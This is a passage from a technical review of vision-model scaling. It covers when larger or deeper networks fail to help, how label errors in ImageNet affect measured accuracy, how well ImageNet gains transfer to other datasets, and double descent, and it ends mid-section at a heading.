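Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, makes the stronger claim that deeper vision transformers often perform worse than shallower ones. He compared trained versions of ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L layer by layer. His main evidence is the arrangement of the final features. In an ideal classifier, the class averages are equally spaced and as far apart as possible. Kumar measured how far each model departed from that arrangement and got 3.42 for ViT-S, 1.68 for ViT-B and 4.17 for ViT-L,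 where lower is better.

Krishna Kumar's proposed mechanism is too much mixing between patches. At each layer, he trained one simple decoder to rebuild a patch's original token from that patch alone, and another to rebuild it from all the patches. The difference between their success rates, which he calls the Information Scrambling Index, measures how far a patch's information has spread to the others. In ViT-B, the index stayed between 0.004 and 0.009 after the first few layers. In ViT-L, it climbed from 0.006 to 0.031 over the second half of the network. He interprets this rise as a sign that those layers mix information without improving it.

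The evidence that larger models perform worse is thin. A linear probe on the final layer scored 78.8% for ViT-S, 84.2% for ViT-B and 85.5% for ViT-L, so accuracy rose with model size. ViT-L also did best on two of the four reported measures of how features are arranged, including how tightly each class clusters.

He also notes that ViT-L takes ten more layers than ViT-B to reach about 60% probe accuracy. But ViT-L has twice as many layers, and both networks reach that accuracy about three quarters of the way through. The study examines three finished networks and changes nothing in their training, so it cannot show that mixing causes harm. It does document a poor return, since doubling the depth and more than tripling the parameters added 1.3 points.

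### Text encoders that are too large

Zero-shot classifiers contain two networks. In CLIP, the 2021 OpenAI model whose design later ones followed, a vision encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption match and different when they don't. Researchers usually enlarge both encoders at once. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) varied their sizes separately in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*. They combined five vision encoders of 10 to 352 million parameters with six text encoders of 3 to 145 million, trained all 30 pairs on 3 million and on 12 million captioned images, and averaged the results over 30 zero-shot tasks.

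For most vision encoders, accuracy rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. With an 86-million-parameter vision encoder and 12 million training images, the best text encoder had 37 million parameters and averaged 38.2%, while one with 145 million averaged 37.0%. The standard pairing of the same vision encoder with a 63-million-parameter text encoder scored 37.7%, and a pair with 55% fewer parameters in total scored 37.9%. These differences are small, but the smallest drop from enlarging the text encoder appeared again when the team repeated the training with three random seeds.

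Total size predicted the scores badly, and a formula that treats the two encoders differently predicted them well:

score = (β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ V) × (1 − e^(−kT)) × exp(−c × (log₁₀(V/T) − r₀)²)

V and T are the sizes of the vision and text encoders in millions of parameters. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with V. The second rises towards 1 ever more slowly as T grows. The third is a penalty for a mismatch between the two sizes, and it disappears when V/T is about 2.1. The formula has five constants fitted to 30 networks, so it describes this experiment, and Char and colleagues do not offer it as a general law.

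The cause seems to be overfitting. Larger text encoders always fitted the training data better, even where zero-shot scores fell. Doubling the weight decay on the text encoder alone raised the encoder pair that scored 37.0% to 39.3%, better than any other pair with that vision encoder. Doubling it on the vision encoder alone lowered the score. Linear probes, which do not use the text encoder, never got worse as it grew.

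Twelve million images is little data for such models, and Char and colleagues expect the best size for the text encoder to increase with the amount of data. Consistent with this, Mishra and colleagues found that on Meta's far larger dataset, enlarging an ordinary text encoder from 12 layers to 36 raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.2% to 72.1%. But when they replaced the text encoder with a frozen billion-parameter language model, ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.1%, although the model got better at matching videos with advertisements.

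### Small networks on larger pictures

A network can also do more computation per image without gaining parameters. ViT-B/16 divides each image into four times as many patches as ViT-L/32, which has 3.5 times the parameters. When pre-trained on JFT-300M with roughly equal compute, ViT-B/16 reached 84.2% accuracy and ViT-L/32 reached 84.4%. ViT-B/16 was three points more accurate when both were pre-trained on the 14-million-image dataset.

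Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to already trained networks in *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?* They run a small frozen network on the image at its usual size, then double the image's width and height, cut it into four tiles and run the network on each tile. They shrink the tiles' combined features to the original grid and attach them to the features from the first run. With two or three image sizes, ViT-B and ViT-L often matched or beat ViT-H and ViT-G at classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Larger networks still did better on rare and difficult examples.

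The method reduces parameters and memory use more than computation. With two image sizes, the network runs five times, so ViT-B/16 needs about 88 billion multiply-adds. That is more than the 61 billion for a single run of ViT-L/16 and about half of what ViT-H/14 needs. A third size adds nine more tiles and brings the total to about 245 billion, well above ViT-H/14.

Fu and colleagues got better results from a small network by changing what it learns. In self-distillation, the student also has to fill in hidden patches of the image. Earlier teams chose these patches at random, but Fu and colleagues always hide the ones that contain the edges of objects, and require the student to predict where those edges run. Their LingBot-Vision has 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 161 million images, a tenth as many as DINOv3. It beat the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 at estimating depth from a single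 photograph of a room, and a distilled version with 0.3 billion parameters matched DINOv3 on that test.

The advantage is specific to tasks where edges matter. In a trial on ImageNet alone, the finished method raised the share of correct depth estimates from 81.4% to 84.9%, but classification accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.4%. Half of the gain in classification accuracy came from an unrelated update to the network's design.

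## 2019 to 2026: how much of the remaining error lies in the labels

The best ImageNet scores have hardly moved since 2022, although the largest vision transformers have grown more than fivefold. Either the models have stopped getting better at recognising objects, or ImageNet's labels are too flawed to measure the improvement. Several teams have checked the validation labels by hand to find out which.

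### Why one label per image fails

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes label errors that arise when workers can only confirm or reject a single proposed class name. A worker shown only the word "quill" may accept a picture of a feather boa. If a picture shows several objects, the label names whichever one the original image search was for. Some classes also duplicate each other, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

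*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) also describes problems with the class definitions. WordNet, the source of the class names, defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, but ImageNet's "tiger cat" pictures include ordinary tabbies, South American wild cats and tigers. In the team's test, the zero-shot classifier OpenCLIP labeled 57% of the class's training pictures as tabbies, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. The "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set.

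Some photographs have two labels. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set, each labeled differently there. Their 3-billion-parameter vision transformer, ViT-3B, matched the validation label on only 42.5% of these images, but scored 93.4% when they accepted any valid label.

### The ReaL labels

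Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set in 2020 and called the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels". Nineteen classifiers first proposed labels for every picture. Five experts fully labelled 256 pictures, and the team used these to pick six classifiers that together proposed 97% of the correct labels. If all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it. Five paid raters checked each of the other 24,889 pictures. They saw up to eight candidate classes side by side and answered yes, no or maybe to each. To combine the answers, the team used a statistical model that estimates how often each rater errs. This gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the team dropped the 3,163 pictures that had none.

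A classifier's ReaL accuracy is the share of pictures for which its first guess matches any of the new labels.

| Classifier | Original labels | ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| BiT-L, pre-trained on 300 million images | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Noisy Student, a very large EfficientNet | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original ImageNet labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

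The predictions of BiT-L and Noisy Student match the ReaL labels more often than the original labels do. Noisy Student leads BiT-L by 0.8 points on the original labels, but by almost nothing on ReaL. Each point gained on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL among the less accurate half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

Progress looks better when measured as the share of errors removed. From ResNet-50 to BiT-L, error fell by 48% on the original labels and by 45% on the ReaL labels, so most of the improvement was genuine.

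Flawed labels also harm training. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels didn't match BiT-L's predictions, and changed the loss function so that a network could assign several labels to one picture. After 900 passes through the data, a ResNet-50 scored 78.5% on the original validation labels, compared with 75.9% with ordinary training.

### How many labels are wrong

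Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures from scratch. Their seven annotators were not experts, but the team trained them and gave them related classes in groups. Before labelling any pictures of a class, annotators studied them and wrote a working definition. They then used software suggestions to help draw a box around every object that stands out at first sight. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. This figure includes the labels of the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One third of the pictures have more than one valid label. Earlier relabellings had put that share between 11% and 22%, partly because they searched less exhaustively.

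The relabellings often disagree with each other. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to Volkov and colleagues' annotations and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of pictures, so both reject the original label for about 6%. Vasudevan and colleagues cite a similar estimate, 5.8%, from an earlier study in which workers checked labels that an algorithm had flagged. An estimate of 6% wrong labels is therefore fairly safe, but higher estimates depend on who did the labelling.

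### Reviews of the remaining mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues started from the model's mistakes instead. They used ViT-3B, which has a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. On 20,000 validation images for which an earlier panel had listed the valid labels, it made 676 apparent mistakes, and five reviewers examined them all. When ViT-3B called a plain yellow car a taxi, for example, the reviewers worked out the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and accepted the answer.

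In 298 of the 676 cases, the prediction was correct or unclear, or the original label was wrong. That left 378 mistakes, about 1.9% of the pictures. In nearly two thirds of these, the model confused similar classes, such as two breeds of large white dog. The reviewers rated 41% of the 378 mistakes as major, meaning a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one case, ViT-3B labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

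A repeat of the review for Greedy Soups, a model with 90.9% top-1 accuracy, found 249 mistakes, 36% of them major. On 1,000 images that human experts had also labelled, Greedy Soups gave a valid answer 98.6% of the time and the best expert 97.4%, although the expert was slightly better on objects other than animals and plants.

Such a review takes far too long to repeat for hundreds of models, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do it and applied it to 962 of them. The program tries a series of explanations for each error, from the most forgivable to the least, and stops at the first that fits:

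1. The predicted class means the same as the label or includes it.
2. The predicted object is in the picture, but the original label names another one.
3. The prediction and a valid label belong to the same group of easily confused classes. The team drew up 161 such groups.
4. The picture shows something outside the 1,000 classes that resembles the predicted class.
5. The picture is an untypical example of its class.
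6. The predicted class often appears alongside the true one, as skis do with ski masks.

Peychev and colleagues classify an error as a severe failure if none of their explanations covers it. One of those explanations, missing labels, accounts for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. Severe failures fall faster than top-1 error as models improve, and for man-made objects the decline is about three times as steep above roughly 80% top-1 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy therefore understates progress, but it is still useful for ranking models. Larger models were more accurate, but they had about the same share of severe failures as smaller models of equal accuracy.

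The program classed as severe failures 16% of the ViT-3B mistakes that the human reviewers had been able to explain, so in that respect it is stricter than they were. Its category matched theirs for 73% of the others. It is also lenient by design, because it assigns the mildest explanation whenever several fit.

Guo examined the 1,892 images, 3.8% of the validation set, that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels get wrong. According to annotations by Volkov and colleagues, 61% of these images have a wrong label, and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier names correctly.

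Some pictures are genuinely hard, however. Guo also collected the 5,735 pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers miss, and kept the 444 that show only their labelled class according to both relabellings. A separate group of 36 models scored just 44% on those.

### Classifiers that reproduce wrong labels

ViT-3B had an error of about 2% after Vasudevan and colleagues' review, but EVA-02, a vision transformer of similar top-1 accuracy, has an error of 8.6% on Volkov and colleagues' labels. The main reason is probably that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only the cases in which a model's answer differed from the existing labels, so nobody checked those in which it gave the same wrong answer as the original label. Annotators who start from scratch catch these cases. About two thirds of EVA-02's errors on the new labels are on pictures whose original label the annotators rejected.

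Classifiers can learn the kinds of errors found in validation labels, because people made the training labels in the same way. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators relabelled the validation images of 625 classes. They rejected the original label of 2,972 images but found another class that fits. The published scores imply that EVA-02 gave the rejected label for about 61% of those 2,972 images and a valid one for 28%. Some of the rejections may be annotators' mistakes.

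Beyer and colleagues had found the same habit by calculating how often a perfect observer would match the original label if it picked at random among the valid ones. For "desktop computer" the figure is 30%, since most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student scored 71% on that class. The same calculation using Volkov and colleagues' labels for the whole validation set gives at most about 73%. Scores near 91% are possible only because classifiers have learned which of several objects ImageNet's labels tend to name, and which errors are common in those labels.

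Multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, have had less of this training. Kisel and colleagues tested five of them in three ways. In one test, the models described each picture freely and software matched the answer to the nearest class name. In the other two, they chose from four options or from all 1,000 classes. Scores depended heavily on the test. The open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0% on the original labels with free answers, but 43.4% with the full list when any answer outside the list counted as wrong. Multiple choice inflates scores, and using easily confused classes as the wrong options lowered them by 10 to 15%.

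On the new labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02 went from 90.1% to 90.0%, shrinking the gap between them from 13.7 points to 7.7. These scores count every answer as correct on the 4.3% of pictures with no valid class, which helps the weaker model more. Volkov and colleagues left those pictures out and found the same pattern over all 1,000 classes, with GPT-5.4 rising from 72.5% to 77.6% and EVA-02 from 91.33% to 91.38%. So part of the supervised models' lead comes from having learned ImageNet's labeling conventions, but a large lead remains on pictures with one valid label that matches the original, where EVA-02 scores 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.9%.

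### Subtracting the floor

Suppose a classifier scores 91%, and five of its nine points of error come from bad labels, so only four can be removed. A model that scores 92% removes 11% of all the errors but 25% of the removable ones. A model that scores 94% removes a third of all the errors and three quarters of the removable ones.

The next table applies this to scores from earlier sections and gives the share of the remaining errors above the floor that each step removed.

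| Step | Top-1 accuracy | No floor | Floor of 5 points | Floor of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → EfficientNet-B7 | 76.1% → 84.3% | 34% | 43% | 52% |
| EfficientNet-B7 → ViT-H/14 | 84.3% → 88.1% | 24% | 36% | 49% |
| ViT-H/14 → CoCa | 88.1% → 91.0% | 24% | 42% | 74% |

Without a floor, progress slows after the first step. With a floor of five points, progress is roughly steady, and with a floor of eight points, the last step is by far the largest. The steps also differ in training data and recipe, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

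Nobody knows the lowest error that ImageNet's labels allow. Guo's 1,892 pictures suggest a floor of about three points for ordinary supervised classifiers, since roughly that much of their shared error is on pictures with wrong or several labels. A model that learns more of the labelling habits can get below that floor, so gains near it are hard to interpret and may not mean that the model recognises objects any better.

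### Where the record stands

Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, a leaderboard updated in May 2026, has CoCa's fine-tuned 91.0% from 2022 in first place, ahead of ViT-G/14 at 90.45% and EVA-02 at 90.06%. The leaderboard has only 22 entries and leaves out at least one higher score. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) introduced Lion, an optimiser found by an automated search, and reports that BASIC, an image-text model trained with Lion, beat the previous best fine-tuned result by 0.1 points, or 50 pictures on this test. That would put it at about 91.1%.

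The higher scores reported for EVA-02 and Greedy Soups are not comparable with CoCa's 91.0%, which was measured on all 50,000 pictures with the original labels. EVA-02's 91.38% was measured with the new labels, with synonyms accepted and 1,886 pictures left out. Greedy Soups' 98.6% was measured on a subset of the pictures, with any valid label accepted.

The record may also have stalled because the leading laboratories stopped competing for it. For most of the large vision models of 2025 and 2026 described earlier, the published scores come from linear probes or zero-shot classification instead of fine-tuning. Mishra and colleagues claim a new best for Xray-Visual, but they mean linear probing, and ViT-22B had already scored slightly higher by that method. If few teams still fine-tune their largest models for ImageNet, a flat record is weak evidence that accuracy has reached a ceiling.

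Lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, because linear-probe scores have stalled too and teams still compete on those. A small test by Vasudevan and colleagues suggests that top-1 accuracy misses real differences between the best models. They collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. The fine-tuned CoCa got 42 of them right and Greedy Soups got 19, although their top-1 accuracies are 91.0% and 90.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Greedy Soups because it was one of the four models used to choose the pictures. A zero-shot version of CoCa, also one of the four, got 24 right.

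## 2018 to 2026: where larger models gain little on other data

ImageNet's flawed labels can hide an improvement, so it helps to test classifiers on other datasets too. Researchers have compared them on photographs of pets and cars, satellite images, pictures of skin lesions, and brain scans. The gain from a bigger or more accurate network varies widely among these datasets.

### Photographs from the web

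Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They tested them on 12 other datasets, including food, pets, cars, textures and scenes, with 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. To average over easy and hard datasets, they converted each accuracy p into log odds:

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

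On the log-odds scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for far more than a rise from 50% to 55%, because it roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. The paper then correlated each network's ImageNet accuracy with its average on the other datasets.

| How the network learned the new task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the frozen, pre-trained network | 0.99 |
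| Fine-tuning of the pre-trained network | 0.96 |
| Training from scratch, five datasets with over 10,000 images | 0.86 |
| Training from scratch, seven smaller datasets | 0.29 |

Pre-trained networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were nearly always more accurate on other datasets too. When networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, the choice of network made little difference, and the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on those datasets was not statistically significant.

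The 0.99 correlation also depends on training the networks with the same recipe. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available networks instead, the correlation for frozen networks almost disappeared. Four settings common in published recipes, including label smoothing and dropout, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but on the other datasets they made as much difference as replacing the worst of the 16 networks with the best.

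A second test kept ImageNet's classes and changed only the pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could and built a new test set of 10,000 images, known as ImageNet-V2. Every deep network lost 11 to 14 points. Across the networks, top-1 accuracy in per cent followed a straight line:

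new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The latest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier networks did, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old validation images, the latest ones should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, the accuracies almost exactly matched the old ones.

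"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also reports no diminishing returns, which is true in percentage points. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, accuracy rose by 21.8 points on the original test images and 23.0 on the new ones. But the same step removed 50% of the errors on the original images and only 41% on the new ones.

### Cracks, power lines and insects

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) drew 500 convolutional designs at random, each needing 360 to 400 million operations per image, about as many as EfficientNet-B0. They trained each design from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets, then compared the rankings using rank correlation. A value of 1 means that two datasets put the designs in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

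| Dataset | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 |

The concrete result arose because nearly every design had an error rate under 0.5%, which left no meaningful differences to rank. The negative values are more surprising, since they mean that picking a design by its ImageNet score would be worse than picking one at random. Depth explains much of this. On power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100, error rose with the number of blocks. The best designs there had fewer than ten blocks, while the best on ImageNet had at least ten.

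All 500 designs use about the same amount of computation, so deeper ones are usually also narrower. The study tests how to divide a fixed amount of computation between depth and width, but doesn't test whether more computation would help. The training was also basic, with ten passes through ImageNet and no pre-training for the other datasets.

### Six practical datasets

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 pre-trained networks, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt and three vision transformers, and tuned the training settings for each. All 12 datasets in the 2018 study had come from the web, mostly through keyword searches, so they instead chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. They fitted a line through the results of the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The slope gives the points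 gained on the new task for each point gained on ImageNet, with every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Classes | Training images | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 28 | 22,582 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 15 | 14,071 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in pictures of skin lesions | 2 | 46,372 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 5 | 17,118 | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retina pictures | 5 | 2,930 | 0.01 |
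| Land use in satellite pictures | 10 | 21,600 | 0.00 |

A model that scores ten points higher on ImageNet thus gains about three points on the protein images, one on the camera traps, and half a point or less on the other four datasets.

The satellite task left little room for improvement, as every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. The retina task left more. It is scored by agreement with doctors' grades, where 1 is perfect, and the winner of a public contest on the same data reached 0.936. Fang and colleagues submitted a ResNet-50 trained with larger pictures, stronger augmentation and extra data, and it scored 0.896. A ResNet-152 trained the same way scored 0.890, so the extra hundred layers gave no gain. The training changes added at least 0.03 over their original networks.

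The cassava contest had a similar result. Its winning team reported 89.5% accuracy for EfficientNet-B4, 89.4% for a MobileNet and 88.8% for a vision transformer, but 91.3% for the three combined.

Fang and colleagues also found that parameter count predicted the results no better than ImageNet accuracy did. They attribute their results to the kind of image, since their six datasets are further from ImageNet than the earlier 12 by a standard measure of distance between image collections. Distance can't fully explain the results, because microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet and gave the steepest slope. The protein task also had the most room for improvement, which may matter more than resemblance to ImageNet.

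Two results give reason for less pessimism. A CLIP vision transformer, trained on a much broader set of images and given larger input images, reached 83.4% on the camera traps, better than any of the 19 networks. Fang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with their own procedure and found that accuracy on it correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy, whereas Tuggener and colleagues had found a slightly negative correlation. Pre-training and a wider range of networks probably explain the difference.

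### How transfer saturates

The largest study of this question has far bigger networks. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, gathered more than 4,800 training runs at Google, on networks of ten million to ten billion parameters. Most were vision transformers, and all had pre-trained on JFT-300M or on the wider ImageNet collection. For more than 20 other tasks, Abnar and colleagues plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the pre-training data. The best networks followed

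new-task error = k × (pre-training error)^α + c

where k, α and c are constants fitted for each task. The constant c is the error that would remain if a network classified its pre-training images perfectly. Suppose k is 0.5, α is 2 and c is 10%. Cutting the pre-training error from 60% to 50% then lowers the new-task error from 28% to 22.5%, but cutting it from 20% to 10% lowers it only from 12% to 10.5%.

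The constant c was well above zero for many tasks. It fell when the new task had more labelled examples. It also changed with the pre-training dataset, so wrong labels in the new task can't be the only cause, because they would be the same whatever the network had pre-trained on.

Saturation came earliest for images of colorectal tissue and aerial images of land use. Features from a middle layer of the network worked at least as well on these tasks as those from the last layer. The last layer was best for ImageNet, whose images resemble the pre-training data. The top layers of a large network seem to specialise in distinctions that don't appear in tissue samples.

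Abnar and colleagues then trained four sizes of vision transformer themselves, from 9 to 324 million parameters, on different amounts of data and for different lengths of time. Size had the largest effect of the three. But all the runs lay on one curve relating pre-training accuracy to accuracy on other tasks, so knowing a network's size added little to a prediction based on its pre-training accuracy. Training settings could move a network off the curve. Stronger weight decay on the final layer lowered pre-training accuracy and raised accuracy on some other tasks, and the best value differed between tasks.

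Nearly all of these tests train a linear classifier on a frozen network with at most 25 labelled images per class, which is the hardest condition for a network whose features don't suit the task. An experiment at Meta gives an idea of how much freezing hurts performance. In *Rapidly Deploying On-Device Eye Tracking by Distilling Visual Foundation Models*, Jiang, Kundu and colleagues (2026) estimated where people were looking from infrared pictures of their eyes, which means predicting an angle instead of a class. They trained on computer-generated images of eyes and tested on real ones.

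| Network | Parameters | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, frozen, with a linear layer | 86 million | 5.47° |
| Small specialised network | 256,000 | 3.48° |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | 86 million | 2.01° |
| Small network distilled from an improved DINOv3 | 256,000 | 1.44° |
| Small network trained on real, labelled eyes | 256,000 | 0.82° |

The frozen network did worse than one with 336 times fewer parameters, but fine-tuning reversed the order. The last row shows that real labels helped more than all the extra size, though a team developing a new headset doesn't have such labels yet.

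### Small datasets and double descent

Many practical datasets have only a few thousand labelled images, and the usual remedy is to pre-train on a large general collection. The traditional worry is that a large network will overfit without pre-training. According to textbook statistics, the error on new images falls as a network grows, reaches a minimum, then rises without falling again.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Double Descent* that test error often falls a second time as networks grow. Their main experiment varied the width of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network's four stages have k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and they trained versions with k ranging from very small values up to the standard 64. They gave 15% of the training images a random wrong label and ran each network through the data 4,000 times. As k grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak near the width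 at which the network could only just fit all its training images, and then fell again.

The position of the peak depends on more than the number of parameters, so Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T:

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T, given n training images, reaches an average training error of at most ε

They set ε to about 0.1. Training for longer raises the EMC, since a network given more time can fit more images. They hypothesize that anything that raises the EMC lowers the test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training images, but may raise or lower the error when the two are about equal.

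They offer an intuition for the peak. At the threshold, essentially one setting of the weights fits the training images, and fitting a few wrong labels distorts everything else the network has learned. A much wider network can fit the same images in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels without much damage to the rest. Theorists have proved something similar for linear models, but for deep networks it remains a conjecture.

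The hypothesis also implies that extra data can make a network perform worse. More images move the threshold towards larger networks, so a network that was well past it may now be at it. For one simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, four times as many training images brought no improvement within a range of widths.

Wrong labels make the peak much more visible. According to *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), a two-layer network trained on 4,000 handwritten digits improved steadily with width when all the labels were right, but a clear peak appeared when 10% or 20% were wrong. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reviews earlier findings that the peak grows with the share of wrong labels. Even without added label errors, Nakkiran and colleagues saw a peak on CIFAR-100 and a plateau on CIFAR-10.

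The effect probably matters less in ordinary practice than in these experiments. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, links it to training without early stopping or regularisation, and most recipes for small datasets use at least one of the two. Augmentation alone is not enough to prevent it. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels still showed the peak despite shifted and mirrored images and batch normalisation, with the threshold at a base width of 18.

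Double descent also poorly explains why a 1,202-layer ResNet did worse than a 110-layer one on CIFAR-10. Both networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so under double descent the deeper one should do better, unless both were still close to the threshold.

### An Alzheimer's comparison from 2026

The need to choose a network for a small dataset comes up most often in medical imaging. In *A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection*, Zuniga, Orozco-Rosas and Picos (2026) fine-tuned ten ImageNet-trained networks to sort single slices from MRI brain scans into four classes, from no dementia to moderate dementia. They trained the networks on 2,500 different slices, chose the best version of each on 800 validation slices, and tested it on 600 more.

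| Network | Parameters (millions) | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.3 | 93.8% | 94.0% | 36 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.4 | 95.3% | 94.0% | 36 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 93.6% | 93.3% | 40 |
| ResNet-101 | 43.0 | 93.9% | 92.2% | 47 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.2 | 93.0% | 91.7% | 50 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.9 | 93.5% | 90.0% | 60 |
| VGG-16 | 134.3 | 96.4% | 95.3% | 28 |

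Zuniga and colleagues conclude that greater depth lowers accuracy within a family, and they suspect that the deeper networks have too much capacity for so few images. The evidence for this is weak. ResNet-101 made only 11 more errors than ResNet-18 on 600 test images, and on a test set that size chance alone typically moves an accuracy near 93% by about a point either way. They trained each network once, so the effect of a different random seed is unknown. The pattern disappears on the validation slices, where ResNet-101 got 751 of 800 right and ResNet-18 got 750. The table does support the weaker claim that ResNet-101 gained nothing from its extra size and training time.

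VGG-16, the largest network, did best, but this is weaker evidence for larger models than its total size suggests. Most of its parameters are in the fully connected layers, and its convolutional part is close in size to ResNet-18. It also kept its pre-trained classifier, while most of the others started with a new one. The smallest network, MobileNetV3-L, did worst, at 88.2%.

A more serious problem, which affects all ten scores, is that Zuniga and colleagues split the data by slice and not by person, so slices of one brain can be in both the training and the test set. The full collection has 86,437 slices from 416 people, or about 200 per person. At that rate, the 488 slices of moderate dementia probably come from two or three people. VGG-16 correctly classified all 150 test slices in that class, but it may have done so by recognising brains it had seen in training. Zuniga and colleagues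 argue that the ranking is still valid because every network used the same split, but this kind of leak could favour whichever network memorises best.

### The number of classes

In *An empirical study of the relation between network architecture and complexity*, Konuk and Smith (2019) used ResNets of different depths and widths to test whether telling more classes apart calls for a larger network. They increased the number of classes from a few to 3,761, all from the wider ImageNet collection, with about 400 training images per class. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes. Larger networks were more accurate at every number of classes, and their lead in percentage points grew as classes were added.

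When Konuk and Smith instead kept the total at 100,000 images, the networks' accuracies began to converge at a low level as the number of classes grew. With 3,761 classes, each class had about 27 images. That is close to 25, the number below which Hestness and colleagues' networks had done little better than guessing. A larger network needs enough examples per class before its size helps. Konuk and Smith added classes in only one order and did not finish some planned repetitions, so the exact slopes are less reliable than the direction of the trend.

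Tuggener and colleagues also trained their 500 designs on 100, 10, 5 or 2 of ImageNet's classes. The table gives the correlation of error with depth (the total number of blocks) and with total width. A negative correlation means that error tends to fall as depth or width grows.

| Classes | Correlation of error with depth | Correlation of error with width |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.21 | −0.51 |
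| 100 | −0.02 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| 5 | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.18 |

With few classes, deeper networks did worse, and width still helped, but less. This seems to conflict with Konuk and Smith, who found that larger networks always did better. But Tuggener and colleagues kept the amount of computation constant, so adding layers meant making them narrower, whereas Konuk and Smith added layers without this trade-off. For a problem with two or five classes, a modest number of wide layers therefore works better when computation is fixed.

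Picking a design by its score on a version of ImageNet with about as many classes as the target dataset also works better than using its score on all 1,000 classes. Matching the number of classes raised the average rank correlation between ImageNet and the eight other datasets from 0.19 to 0.51.

### When a very small network stops improving

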